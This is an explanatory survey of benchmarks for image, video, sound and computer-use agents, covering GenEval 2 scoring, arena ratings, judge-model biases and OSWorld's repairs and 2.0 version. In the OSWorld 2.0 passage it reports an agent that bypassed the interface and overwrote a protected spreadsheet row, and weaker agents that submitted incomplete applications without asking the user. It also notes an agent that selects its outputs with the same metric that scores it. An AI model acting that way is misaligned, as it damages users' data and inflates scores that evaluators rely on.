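The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is right, because one low probability lowers it more than it lowers the AM.

Suppose the prompt is "two striped cats behind a violin", but the picture shows two striped cats in front of a violin. The VQA model might give 0.95 for the cats, 0.95 for the violin, 0.9 for the stripes, 0.9 for the count and 0.2 for "behind". The arithmetic mean is 3.9 / 5 = 0.78. The product of the five numbers is 0.146, and its fifth root, the geometric mean, is 0.68. A person applying the strict rule would give the picture zero, because the cats are in the wrong place.

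The geometric mean (GM) can therefore be high even when an image fails part of its prompt, and the longer the prompt, the higher the score. If one atom has a probability of 0.2 and all the others are certain, the score is 0.58 for a three-atom prompt and 0.85 for a ten-atom one. VQA models often give probabilities closer to 0 or 1. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the model gave two wrong counts probabilities below one in ten million, and the GM for the seven atoms was 0.01. But with only one failure that clear, and the other six atoms certain, the score would still be about 0.10.

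All eight models in the study scored higher on GM than with people, by 2.7 to 13.6 points. The largest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which scored 44.6 on GM and 31.0 with people. Both methods ranked the models in nearly the same order. Only Flux.1-dev was out of place, and its human score was within 1.3 points of the two models that overtook it on GM. GM scores are therefore useful for ranking models, but they aren't the percentage of pictures that were right.

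The same holds for single images, where Soft-TIFA GM had an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA, when all three used the same VQA model. Because AUROC only measures ranking, a scorer can have a high AUROC even if its scores are far too high.

AM is closer to the corresponding human score. For Gemini, AM is 82.8 and the human score is 84.4. But the VQA model was much stricter than people about verbs, such as whether one animal was chasing another. Across Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, people judged 65.0% of verbs correct on average, while the average automatic score was 31.4.

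### How much of the difficulty is arithmetic

Much of the drop in scores for whole prompts comes from counting a picture as wrong if any part is wrong, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that image models cannot combine things. With rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image got 85.3% of atoms right. If each atom independently had that chance of success, the model would complete 0.853³ = 62% of three-atom prompts and 0.853¹⁰ = 20% of ten-atom prompts. The average over the eight lengths would be 38%, close to the 35.8% that people measured.

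Assuming that errors are independent predicts the share of fully correct images less well for long prompts. Gemini got 84.4% of atoms right on the original prompts. With independent errors at that rate, an average of 47.5% of images would be fully correct on prompts of three to six atoms, and people judged 48.5% to be fully correct. On prompts of seven to ten atoms, the prediction is 24%, but people judged only 13.5% to be fully correct. With about 200 images in each group, the second difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

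So long prompts are harder than the arithmetic predicts. One reason may be that objects and attributes interfere with each other in a crowded picture. Kamath and colleagues observed that many attribute errors came from giving an attribute to the wrong object. Another possible reason is that long prompts contain harder atoms. Three objects with a count and an attribute each make only nine atoms, so a ten-atom prompt must include at least one relation, and models get relations and counts wrong most often. Gemini got 99.0% of objects right but only about 70% of counts and positions. Comparing long and short prompts with the same mix of atoms would help separate the two explanations.

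### Whether newer judges solve the problem

Replacing the detector with a VQA model doesn't by itself prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues scored the same images with three judge models from one family, Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). With VQAScore, each judge agreed well with people on images from models older than itself, and less and less on images from newer ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA. Across all the images, VQAScore's AUROC was 92.4% with the newest judge and 87.0% with the oldest, while Soft-TIFA's was 94.5% with the newest and 93.0% with the oldest.

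Kamath and colleagues suggest that simple questions about single atoms are less sensitive to changes in how images look. That seems plausible, but the older judges are also weaker in general, and newer image models may make subtler mistakes. The test can't fully separate these effects from drift. Soft-TIFA also doesn't do best with every judge, since VQAScore had the higher AUROC with GPT-4o, at 91.2% against 90.6%. They advise against using closed models like GPT-4o because developers can change or withdraw them, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce.

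An earlier study, *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024), was much less favourable to question-based scoring. It introduced T2IScoreScore, a test of the metrics. Each item has one prompt and a set of images with increasing numbers of errors. A good metric should rank the images by number of errors and separate the error levels. TIFA and several similar methods did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, and they did particularly poorly on a hard set of errors that image models had made naturally.

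A few differences could reconcile this with the high AUROC figures. The judge models of 2024 were weaker, and Kamath and colleagues did not include CLIPScore in their comparison. T2IScoreScore also compares images of the same prompt, whereas the AUROC on GenEval 2 pools images from all prompts, and short prompts succeed far more often than long ones. For Gemini's images, people passed 58% of the three-atom prompts and 4% of the ten-atom ones. These published rates imply that a rule based only on prompt length, with shorter prompts scored higher, would have an AUROC of about 75%. The question-based metrics are still well above that, but 75% is a more appropriate baseline than the usual 50%. Comparing images within each prompt would better test whether a metric can pick the better of two images.

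Human judgments can also depend on how people are asked and which prompts are used. For *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100,000 annotations of four image models in four formats: a rating from 1 to 5, marks on individual words of the prompt, yes/no questions, and a choice between two images. On one set of prompts, Imagen did significantly worse than Muse when people marked words, tied with it on ratings and yes/no questions, and did better in direct comparisons. On another set, Imagen did worse in all four formats. Soft-TIFA's AUROC of 94.5% therefore applies to one way of asking people and one set of prompts. With GenEval 2's checklist, people at least judge the same atoms as the automatic scorer.

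### The newest scores

GenEval 2 scores have risen quickly. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a GM of 63.4 for Nano Banana 2, compared with 44.6 for the original Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image). The paper's own system, GenRevisit, reached 84.3. This agent generates an image, checks it, then edits any earlier attempt or starts again, with at most five image calls per prompt. Its image model, Qwen-Image-2512, scored 29.0 on its own.

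It isn't clear how much of this gain people would see. After every attempt, GenRevisit gets feedback on each condition and a Soft-TIFA score, and it submits the image with the highest score. It therefore selects images with the same kind of metric that evaluates it. Bhatnagar found that a vision-language judge passed about a third of the wrong images in this situation. Some of the improvement is surely real, since the feedback identifies mistakes that the agent can fix. A human check of the submitted images would show how much of the improvement is real.

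*EPIC* reports some human judgments of a similar system. The system breaks the prompt into conditions once, checks each image against them, mainly with separate vision tools, and edits or redraws the image until the conditions pass. This raised the GM on GenEval 2 from 34.16 to 71.46. However, in a blind comparison on a different set of 200 prompts, people did not significantly prefer its images to those of four alternatives, including single images from the same model. For prompt matching, they preferred its images 46.7% to 54.1% of the time. Those prompts are more varied and less dense than GenEval 2's, so the gain may be real but limited to prompts that combine many counts, attributes and positions.

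Scores for individual skills need extra care. In the table by Wang and colleagues, the verb scores for Nano Banana (86.7) and Nano Banana 2 (56.1) can't be compared, so the drop doesn't show that the newer model is worse at drawing actions. The first number is identical to the score from human raters in the original GenEval 2 study, while the second appears to be automatic, and the automatic scorer is far too strict on verbs.

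Small differences in GM may also be noise, because the same model draws different images each time. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for one model and 2.4 for another. Averaging four images per prompt halves the standard deviation. The paper also reports results from a second, independent judge that answers the same questions, which is an easy way to notice when a gain depends on errors particular to one judge.

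With harder prompts, it again becomes a problem whether the judge can see the image accurately. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has 801 prompts that require exact results, such as 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every condition on 23.9% of the tasks it was scored on. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote code to draw the pictures, reached 40.5%, though its images were less attractive than those of the best image models.

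Vision-language models are also poor at counting 23 dice. On 117 difficult questions, the judge's direct answers matched people's only 68.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore have the judge draw a box around each object or a line along each pointer, check its own marks, and try again if they are off. An ordinary program then does the counting and geometry. This raised agreement to 91.5% but required about 60 calls to the judge per image. The method resembles GenEval's original design of boxes and rules, with a much more capable model finding the objects.

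When the marking keeps failing, the scorer leaves the task out to avoid an unreliable verdict. This happens much more often with weaker image models (the correlation between a model's failure rate and its score is −0.92). Some omitted images are hard to mark because the model drew the wrong objects or illegible text, so leaving them out probably makes the weaker models look better than they are.

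## Preference votes, and the move to video, sound and mixed media

A picture can pass a checklist, for example by showing two striped cats behind a violin, and still be ugly, so many evaluators ask people which of two pictures they prefer. On LMArena, now called Arena, a user types a prompt, sees one picture from each of two models and picks a winner. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a similar arena in 2024 with ready-made prompts and asked voters which image best reflected the prompt. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, reports that LMArena has collected millions of votes on more than 50 image models.

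### From votes to ratings

Each vote compares only two models, so an arena needs a way to combine votes into one ranking. Most use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, give the standard formula for the chance that model i beats model j, where R is a model's rating:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

If model i leads by 60 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, and the chance of winning is 1/1.71, or 59%. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating changes none of them. A high rating therefore means that voters prefer a model's pictures to the other models' pictures, not that the pictures are good.

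The standard online Elo method updates the ratings after each comparison, so the result can depend on the order of the votes. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, avoids this by fitting all the votes at once. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula. If Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, with a tie counting as half a win for each side, the fitted ratings are the ones that maximise

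L(R) = Σ Wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

If one model wins 59 of 100 votes against another, the fitted rating gap between them is 400 × log₁₀(59/41), or 63 points. The fit can also compare two models that were never paired in a vote, using their results against shared opponents.

Smaller leads take more votes to distinguish from a tie. At the usual 95% confidence level, a 60-point lead takes about 130 direct votes, while a 10-point lead, which means winning 51.4% of votes, takes about 4,600.

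### What a vote measures

A vote records which picture someone liked better overall, but not why. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, measured the effect of one such reason, the attractiveness of the face in the picture. They asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. The participants then rated how attractive each face was. When two faces were both real photographs, participants tended to give the higher rank to the one they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The effect was larger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference.

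Mannering and colleagues then used these rankings to simulate an arena. Attractive AI-generated faces finished about 124 points ahead of less attractive real photographs, which corresponds to winning 67% of votes. This is close to a worst case, because the faces differed by 34 points on a 100-point attractiveness scale and a real arena also has prompts about food, buildings and logos. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

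The bias matters more when developers train on preferences. Preference models predict which image people will like, and developers use them to score and train image generators. Mannering and colleagues used one to steer a generator given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", and the results moved away from the prompt towards what voters like. Their average attractiveness, as estimated by another model, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

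The mix of prompts also affects the ranking. GenArena, which uses a judge model in place of voters, rates image editors separately on basic edits and on combining several reference images. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 leads GPT Image 1 by 61 points on basic edits, so the formula predicts that it wins 59% of comparisons. It trails by 273 points on combining images, which gives it a predicted win rate of only 17%. In an arena that mixed the two tasks, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 would lead only if more than about four in five prompts were basic edits. Arena now offers separate rankings by prompt category and filters out low-quality votes.

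Correcting for who votes is harder. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's data on language models doesn't identify voters, and that one person may have voted many times. Researchers therefore can't use the data to check whether designers and casual users want different things. Alibaba's arena uses more than 200 evaluators from various professions, so more is known about its voters, but there are fewer of them.

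An arena can correct statistically for an influence on votes if it has recorded that influence. *DSArena* (2026), an arena for data analyses, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model for the position in which each answer appeared. An arena could correct for attractive faces in the same way, but only if it had measured how attractive the faces were.

### Replacing voters with a judge model

GenArena covers image editing with 6,086 prompts. Its judge, the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL, receives the instruction and two edited images and must choose one. It then judges the same pair in the opposite order. If it picks the same image both times, that image wins; otherwise, the pair counts as a tie. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the results into ratings.

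The more common method is absolute scoring, in which the judge sees one image and gives it a number. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs that people had already judged. With a small version of Qwen3-VL as the judge, choosing between images matched the human choice more often than comparing two separate scores:

| Test set | Absolute scores | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation (GenAI-Bench) | 49.1% | 60.5% |
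| Image editing (EditScore-Bench) | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Video generation (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Direct choices were also more stable when the judge repeated the task. A judge that gives an image 7 on one run and 8 on the next can reverse a close ranking without noticing any difference between the images. The gain on video was small on VideoGen-RewardBench, but on GenAI-Bench's video pairs the same judge improved from 62.0% to 73.3%.

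Li and colleagues also compared whole rankings with LMArena's. Direct choice gave a rank correlation of 0.86, and absolute scoring gave 0.36. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. This is weaker evidence than the table, because it covers only seven models, the two methods used different judges, and several of the absolute scores came from other papers. On GenArena's full prompt set, the correlation with LMArena was 0.87 for basic edits, 0.80 for edits that need reasoning and 0.50 for combining reference images. Li and colleagues attribute the 0.50 to LMArena's simpler prompts. That may be right, but their judge also matched people less often on these tasks than on the others.

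The full-size judge matched the human choice in only 68.0% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Rankings can still be good because mistakes average out over many pairs. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and the judge agrees with them on 68% of pairs, whichever model wins. The judge will then prefer A 61% of the time. The order is still right, but the rating gap shrinks from 241 points to 76. Averaging doesn't help if the mistakes favour a particular model, and a single judgment about a pair of images remains unreliable.

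### Judge biases and their corrections

Judge models often favour an answer because of its position, and swapping the order corrects this fairly well. They also tend to declare too many ties. When Li and colleagues allowed ties, the judge declared one in nearly 40% of pairs where people saw a clear winner, and it picked the right winner in only 54.9% of such pairs. Forcing a choice raised this to 83.9%. Breaking the ties at random would have raised it to about 74%, so the remaining gain of roughly ten points shows that the judge could detect differences in pairs it had called ties.

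Judges may also favour output from models related to them. GenArena's results show no obvious sign of this, even though a Qwen judge rated Qwen image editors. Among the 11 models with ratings for basic edits on both leaderboards, the newest Qwen editor ranked one place higher on GenArena than on LMArena, and the oldest ranked two places lower. Swapping the order of the images can't remove this bias, or one towards attractive faces, because the favoured image wins in both positions. A better check is to compare the judge's choices with people's, separately for each model and type of prompt.

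Comparing every pair of 14 models in both orders takes 182 judgments per prompt, while absolute scoring takes 14. Checklists make single-image scoring steadier and take less work than comparing pairs. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), four judge models agreed with each other much more when they answered specific questions about an image than when they gave it a score. Soft-TIFA's questions about single atoms rely on the same idea.

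### Video: motion, continuity and physics

Scoring single frames misses much of what goes wrong in a video. A ball can look right in every frame but change size as it rolls, pass through a wall, or disappear behind a box and never come out. Evaluators therefore have to check whether the motion matches the prompt, objects stay the same over time, and events are physically plausible.

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores 46 dimensions in seven domains. Two domains cover instructions and common sense, one covers visual quality, and four cover physics: geometry, materials, motion and mechanics. Each of the 600 scenes has a version that starts from text and one that starts from an image. For 17 of the 25 physical dimensions, specialised vision models measure quantities such as an object's position, size and speed. A program checks the measurements against physical laws, and thresholds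 set by hand turn the result into a score. A judge model scores four dimensions that are hard to measure, such as materials, and helps score four others.

The October 2026 results for text-to-video were as follows, out of 100. The physics column averages the four physical domains.

| Model | Following the prompt | Visual quality | Physics | Mechanics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 46.3 | 30.0 |
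| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 40.1 | 25.3 |
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 36.8 | 24.8 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 36.3 | 22.5 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 36.3 | 18.7 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 35.2 | 20.5 |

MiniMax H3 had the lowest visual quality but the second-best physics score, and Wan2.2 had nearly the best visual quality but the lowest physics score. The four lowest physics scores are too close to rank with confidence. The mechanics scale depends on the thresholds, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the mechanics was right.

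To check the scorer, Chen and colleagues had ten annotators rate videos from three models on each physical dimension. The rank correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.77. In a direct comparison of the two methods, the correlation with human scores was 0.84 for physical measurements and 0.14 for a judge model's scores, because the judge model gave full marks 73.7% of the time. The physical measurements are sensitive to their settings. Raising the object finder's confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 cut one correlation with human scores from 0.60 to 0.13. Chen and colleagues kept the settings that agreed best with the human scores, so agreement may be lower on new videos.

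Judge models may do better on physics when they have a more specific task. *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has Gemini list what should be visible, such as violent bubbling when sodium falls into water, then look for it in the video. The benchmark's physics scores, which also use a specialised model for motion, correlated at 0.83 with expert judgments. The two studies asked people different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a low score for one judge and one prompt doesn't rule out judge models in general.

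### Sound: timing and speech

Sound must also come at the right moment, and any speech must have the right words. To check speech, a program transcribes the audio and compares the transcript with the script. *SyncDPO* (2026), for example, reports the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the script. AVGen-Bench also covers prompts that imply speech without giving a script. For these, a judge model assesses whether the transcript makes sense in the scene. For music, AVGen-Bench converts the audio into notes and checks them against what the prompt requested, such as a C major scale.

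Zhou and colleagues tested 12 systems on 235 prompts. Veo 3.1 scored up to 96 out of 100 on speech, but no system reached 12 on musical pitch. The pitch scores are also the least certain, because the scorer's correlation with experts was 0.55 and the experts often disagreed among themselves. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low correlation to a lack of variation, since nearly all the outputs were bad.

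The timing between sound and picture is hard to score automatically. AVGen-Bench uses Synchformer, a model that estimates the offset between the two. *SyncReward* (Guan, Ba and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools with professional ratings of 1,000 generated clips. Synchformer's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.33 for speech and 0.57 for ambient sounds. One likely reason is that it looks for a shift in time, while generated clips also lack some sounds or include ones that nothing on screen could have made. The paper's own model, trained on 80,000 rated clips, reached 0.80 for speech and 0.82 for ambient sounds. As with any fixed scorer, its agreement with people may fall as generators change.

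A weak timing metric can also mislead developers who optimise for it. When Guan and colleagues used Synchformer to pick the best of 16 clips, an automatic measure of timing error fell from 0.33 to 0.13, but the human preference score rose only from 32% to 39%. Selecting with their own model raised the preference score to 64%. These preference figures are provisional.

### Editing and interleaved output

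An image editor has to make the requested change and leave everything else alone. *IMUG-Bench* (2026) checks these separately, and gives its judge model the earlier images when checking what should have stayed the same. Both checks are necessary because a model could preserve everything by returning the original picture, or follow the instruction perfectly while drawing a new one. Comparing pixels isn't enough to check preservation, because if someone asks for a red car, its reflection in a puddle should turn red too.

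Some models now produce documents that interleave text and images, such as recipes with a picture for each step. The images must match the surrounding text and each other, without repeating. *IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 600 tasks drawn from real travel guides, encyclopedia articles, tutorials and stories. Models write a complete document for five of the seven dimensions it scores. For the other two, fit with context and subject consistency, they receive the beginning of a real document and generate only the next image, so that every model works from the same context.

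The table gives the October 2026 results for Nano Banana 2 and for the open model with the highest average, a version of SenseNova-U1.

| Dimension | Scorer | Nano Banana 2 | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness of text | Judge model compares it with the real text | 90.8 | 27.8 |
| Logic of text | Judge model looks for errors and contradictions | 97.5 | 70.5 |
| Image aesthetics | Image quality model | 82.3 | 78.5 |
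| Image diversity | Similarity of neighbouring images | 83.6 | 93.3 |
| Number of images | Count compared with the real document | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Fit with context | Judge model checks a list of expected content | 76.7 | 85.6 |
| Subject consistency | Similarity to the real image in that place | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Average | | 84.8 | 73.8 |

The automatic scorers agreed with experts on 83.3% of 750 comparisons covering the five more subjective dimensions. Yu and colleagues trained this version of SenseNova-U1 on their own data, partly with rewards based on the same kinds of metrics, so some of its strength may be specific to this benchmark. The original model averaged 71.9.

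### One ranking or many dimensions

Evaluators disagree about whether to compare models by one preference ranking or by many separate scores. The best argument for a single ranking is that people usually have to choose one model, and a vote lets them weigh its strengths and weaknesses. When a benchmark averages separate scores, its builders choose the weights. In IntReal, Nano Banana 2 leads the open model by 11.0 points, but leaving out richness of text cuts the lead to 2.4. AVGen-Bench gives 20% of its total to basic quality, 20% to timing and 60% to seven detailed scores. Sora 2 has the highest average on the detailed scores, but Veo 3.1-fast comes first overall, mostly because of timing. Synchformer supplies half of the timing score.

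Votes can also reflect qualities missing from a list of criteria. But Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *UEval* that win rates need many comparisons and can change when different models take part. The second objection applies less to Bradley-Terry ratings, which account for the strength of opponents. *UEval* instead scores answers that combine text and images against 10,417 written criteria. The best model in its January results, GPT-5-Thinking, met 66.4% of the criteria on average, while the reference answers met 92.2%, a gap that a vote couldn't have measured.

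Separate dimensions are most useful when one kind of failure makes the output useless. Someone who wants video to train robots needs accurate physics, but if they went by PVBench's ranking for visual quality, they would choose Wan2.2 over MiniMax H3. *Qwen-Image-Bench* gives the top image model, GPT Image 2, about 65 out of 100 overall, but no model reached 44 on physical logic, anatomy, animals or contact between objects. Yu and colleagues found that no two of their seven metrics had a correlation of 0.42 or more, which suggests that the metrics measure different things. Low correlations can also come from noisy scorers, so this argument depends on how well the scorers agree with experts.

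This evidence favours separate scores for anyone with a particular use in mind, with overall votes used to check whether the list of dimensions leaves out something people care about. Evaluators can also collect votes on each dimension. For *MOVA* (2026), a model that generates video with sound, people chose the better of two clips separately for prompt matching, synchronisation, lip movement, video quality and sound. This avoids arbitrary weights and unreliable automatic scorers, but it takes more of people's time. It also doesn't fully separate the judgments, since the people asked to rank faces purely on image quality still favoured the attractive ones.

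## Building realistic tasks for computer-use agents

To test whether an agent can operate a computer, evaluators need a computer with working programs, files and accounts in a known starting state, and a way to check what the agent changed. OSWorld provided these for ordinary desktop software in April 2024 and became a popular benchmark, but its developers and users have been finding faults in its tasks ever since.

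### What an agent sees and does in OSWorld

Each task in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs on a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, with the Linux system Ubuntu and an internet connection. A setup file prepares the machine, for example by opening a presentation in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint. The agent receives an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides. It sees a screenshot, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen, or both. It responds with short Python commands that move the mouse, click or type, then sees the result and chooses its next action. When it stops, a checker retrieves the relevant file or setting and scores it against the target state, regardless of the steps the agent took.

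The benchmark has 369 tasks, but eight need Google Drive and often fail to load, so most evaluators run the other 361. About 8% are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent has to say so. Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark task by task, cites an analysis in which most tasks needed fewer than ten clicks, keystrokes or text entries. In one task of typical length, the agent has to fill the background layer of an open image with green.

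In the first results, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. The agents mainly struggled to find the right place to click and to understand how the programs worked.

### The 2025 repair and the scores since

OSWorld's builders spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing it, but AI companies and other users reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. About ten people worked for roughly two months to fix them, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld.

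Many of the problems came from live websites. Some sites blocked the agents as bots, and others changed their design. One task relied on a download button that the website later removed. Other failures came from timing. In one task, the agent has to paste a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document, and the setup program places the cursor by pressing the down key eight times. If LibreOffice is still loading, the setup fails before the agent has done anything. The builders had also overlooked valid solutions. When a user asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, the result is correct whether or not the blank line between them is double-spaced.

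In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. The lab replaced some websites, changed booking dates, and made the checkers accept more solutions. It also moved the virtual machines to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 can run at once, which cut a full evaluation from over ten hours to minutes. The best agent scored 60.76% on the repaired version.

A year later, the best agents scored much higher. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results up to August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, an agent framework that can also run code, reached 90.2%. Small differences between these scores are unreliable because almost every score comes from a single run. One agent that ran ten times had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and if the two Claude models vary as much, the 2.6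 points between them could easily be chance. The step limit matters more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

### What Epoch AI found in the tasks

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks after the repair, when the best scores were close to 70%. One of the two reviewers classified every task, and the other checked a random sample. They concluded that the tasks are realistic but that several faults make the scores hard to interpret.

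About 10% of the tasks had serious errors, which Epoch AI considers normal for AI benchmarks. Some errors make correct work fail. One task asks for the median price in a table, and the answer key contains 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Other errors let poor work pass. In one task, a user finds the cells of a spreadsheet too big and wants to zoom out a little, but the checker accepts any reduction, even from 260% to an unreadable 10%. Because some errors lower scores and others raise them, adding a fixed amount to a score can't correct it.

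An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks from a terminal, the window for typed commands. To install an extension in a code editor, for example, a person would probably click through menus, but the agent can type one line. In a further 30%, commands and scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, a few lines of Python can fill every blank cell in a table with the value above it. Removing an agent's code tool doesn't fully prevent this, since Epoch AI saw agents without one download Python packages for editing spreadsheets. These are legitimate ways to use a computer, but a higher score may reflect better programming rather than better use of menus and buttons.

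Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which they had to do using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Three models scored 98%, losing points mostly by misreading values on the screen, so the best agents can handle a graphical interface well on this kind of work. When agents used code tools instead of the browser, the top models scored about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost, which is a practical reason to avoid clicking.

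Many of OSWorld's instructions are ambiguous. One asks the agent to align the first textbox to the right on one slide, to the centre on the next and to the left on a third. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. An agent that guesses wrong fails even if it can do both. Real users give vague instructions too, so guessing what they mean is useful, but it is a different skill from operating the program.

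### Why scores from different years don't compare

About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend, and the task's checker searches for items at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page. If TripAdvisor redesigns the page, the task becomes unsolvable and every agent's score falls slightly, even though the agents themselves are no worse.

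The builders have also changed the instructions. XLANG Lab writes that its July 2025 update mainly modified the checkers and changed task descriptions only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that the update affected most instructions. About another 10% of the instructions changed after that. Some edits specify a file format, such as .png, that the original didn't. An agent that used to fail because it saved the picture in another format can now pass without having become more capable.

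Such edits improve the benchmark but make new scores harder to compare with old ones. Suppose a benchmark has 361 tasks, and an update repairs 36 that no agent could pass before. If an agent then solves 80% of the repaired tasks, its score rises by about eight percentage points even though the agent hasn't changed. XLANG Lab handled this properly in July 2025 by rerunning a range of agents on the new version, but older papers still show scores from the old one.

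The human score of 72.36% has the same problem. It comes from college students who worked on the original tasks, and some of their failures were probably due to faults that XLANG Lab has since fixed. Agents that score 86% on the repaired version may well be better than those students at these tasks, but measuring the gap would require testing people on the repaired version too.

### How the builders made OSWorld 2.0

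With scores this high, evaluators needed either a finer measure or harder tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) provides a finer measure by dividing more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, of which Claude Opus 5 achieved 75.7%. XLANG Lab and its collaborators instead used much longer tasks and tried to remove the dependence on live websites.

*OSWorld 2.0* looked for task ideas in four ways. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each program from tutorials and drew on online discussions and their own work. Interviews with professionals produced good tasks but took too much effort to do in large numbers. Questionnaires produced few usable tasks, because people misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing details later. A language model proposed many tasks quickly, but these tended to have unrealistic files, string unrelated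 steps together, or overlook other valid solutions, so the team used the model only for ideas.

The 31 self-hosted web services include email, banking, team chat and a visa application portal. Self-hosting prevents anyone else from redesigning the sites or blocking the agent, but the builders had to make the data consistent across services. If an expense claim mentions a flight, the booking email and the bank statement have to show matching dates and amounts, or the agent will find unintended contradictions.

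Some tasks lack information that only the user has, so the builders added a simulated user, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that answers the agent's questions from a short list of facts about the task. In one visa task, evidence of the applicant's finances is missing. A careful agent asks for it, but weaker ones submitted the incomplete application. The simulated user makes such tests repeatable without a person on call, but it is easier to deal with than many real users, who may be slow or mistaken. The benchmark also depends on one company's model, which may become unavailable.

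Other tasks change while the agent works. In a purchasing task, new chat messages arrive while the agent is busy with another request. One replaces a rule the agent has already read, and another later revises the budget and the list of permitted suppliers. An agent that treats its first reading as final will buy the wrong things. A booking task has a pop-up window that moves, so by the time the agent clicks the close button it saw in a screenshot, the button is somewhere else. Only ten of the 108 tasks have information that changes during the run, six have a moving display, and six require the agent to question the user, so the overall score is a poor measure of these skills.

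Each task then went through three audits. A coding agent wrote tests of the checker, two people independently did the whole task, and several leading AI agents attempted it, which helped because agents find solutions that people don't expect. The auditors looked for undeserved passes and for correct work that the checker would reject. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route but its checker only looked at the stops, a driving route would pass. If the auditors couldn't make a task clear and solvable, they removed it.

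### What the longer tasks measured

The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, some 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld, and nearly 70% of the tasks take a skilled person over an hour. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in June 2026, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, which implies that it met about 43% of the checkpoints on an average unfinished task. In the benchmark builders' breakdown of results by task length, none of the agents shown completed any task that takes people longer than 163 minutes.

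Agents could still avoid the graphical interface, although the builders describe operating it as the evaluation's main focus. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, direct edits to files, and commands sent straight to the applications. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between these methods and the visible interface. Bypassing the interface sometimes caused errors, as when GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file in the purchasing task and overwrote a protected row. Epoch AI's objection to OSWorld also applies here, because a score doesn't measure how well an agent uses the graphical interface.

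The step limit can decide which agent looks better. The table gives partial scores from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

| Steps allowed | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 46.7% | 20.3% |
| 300 | 49.5% | 39.8% |
| 500 | 49.5% | 49.1% |

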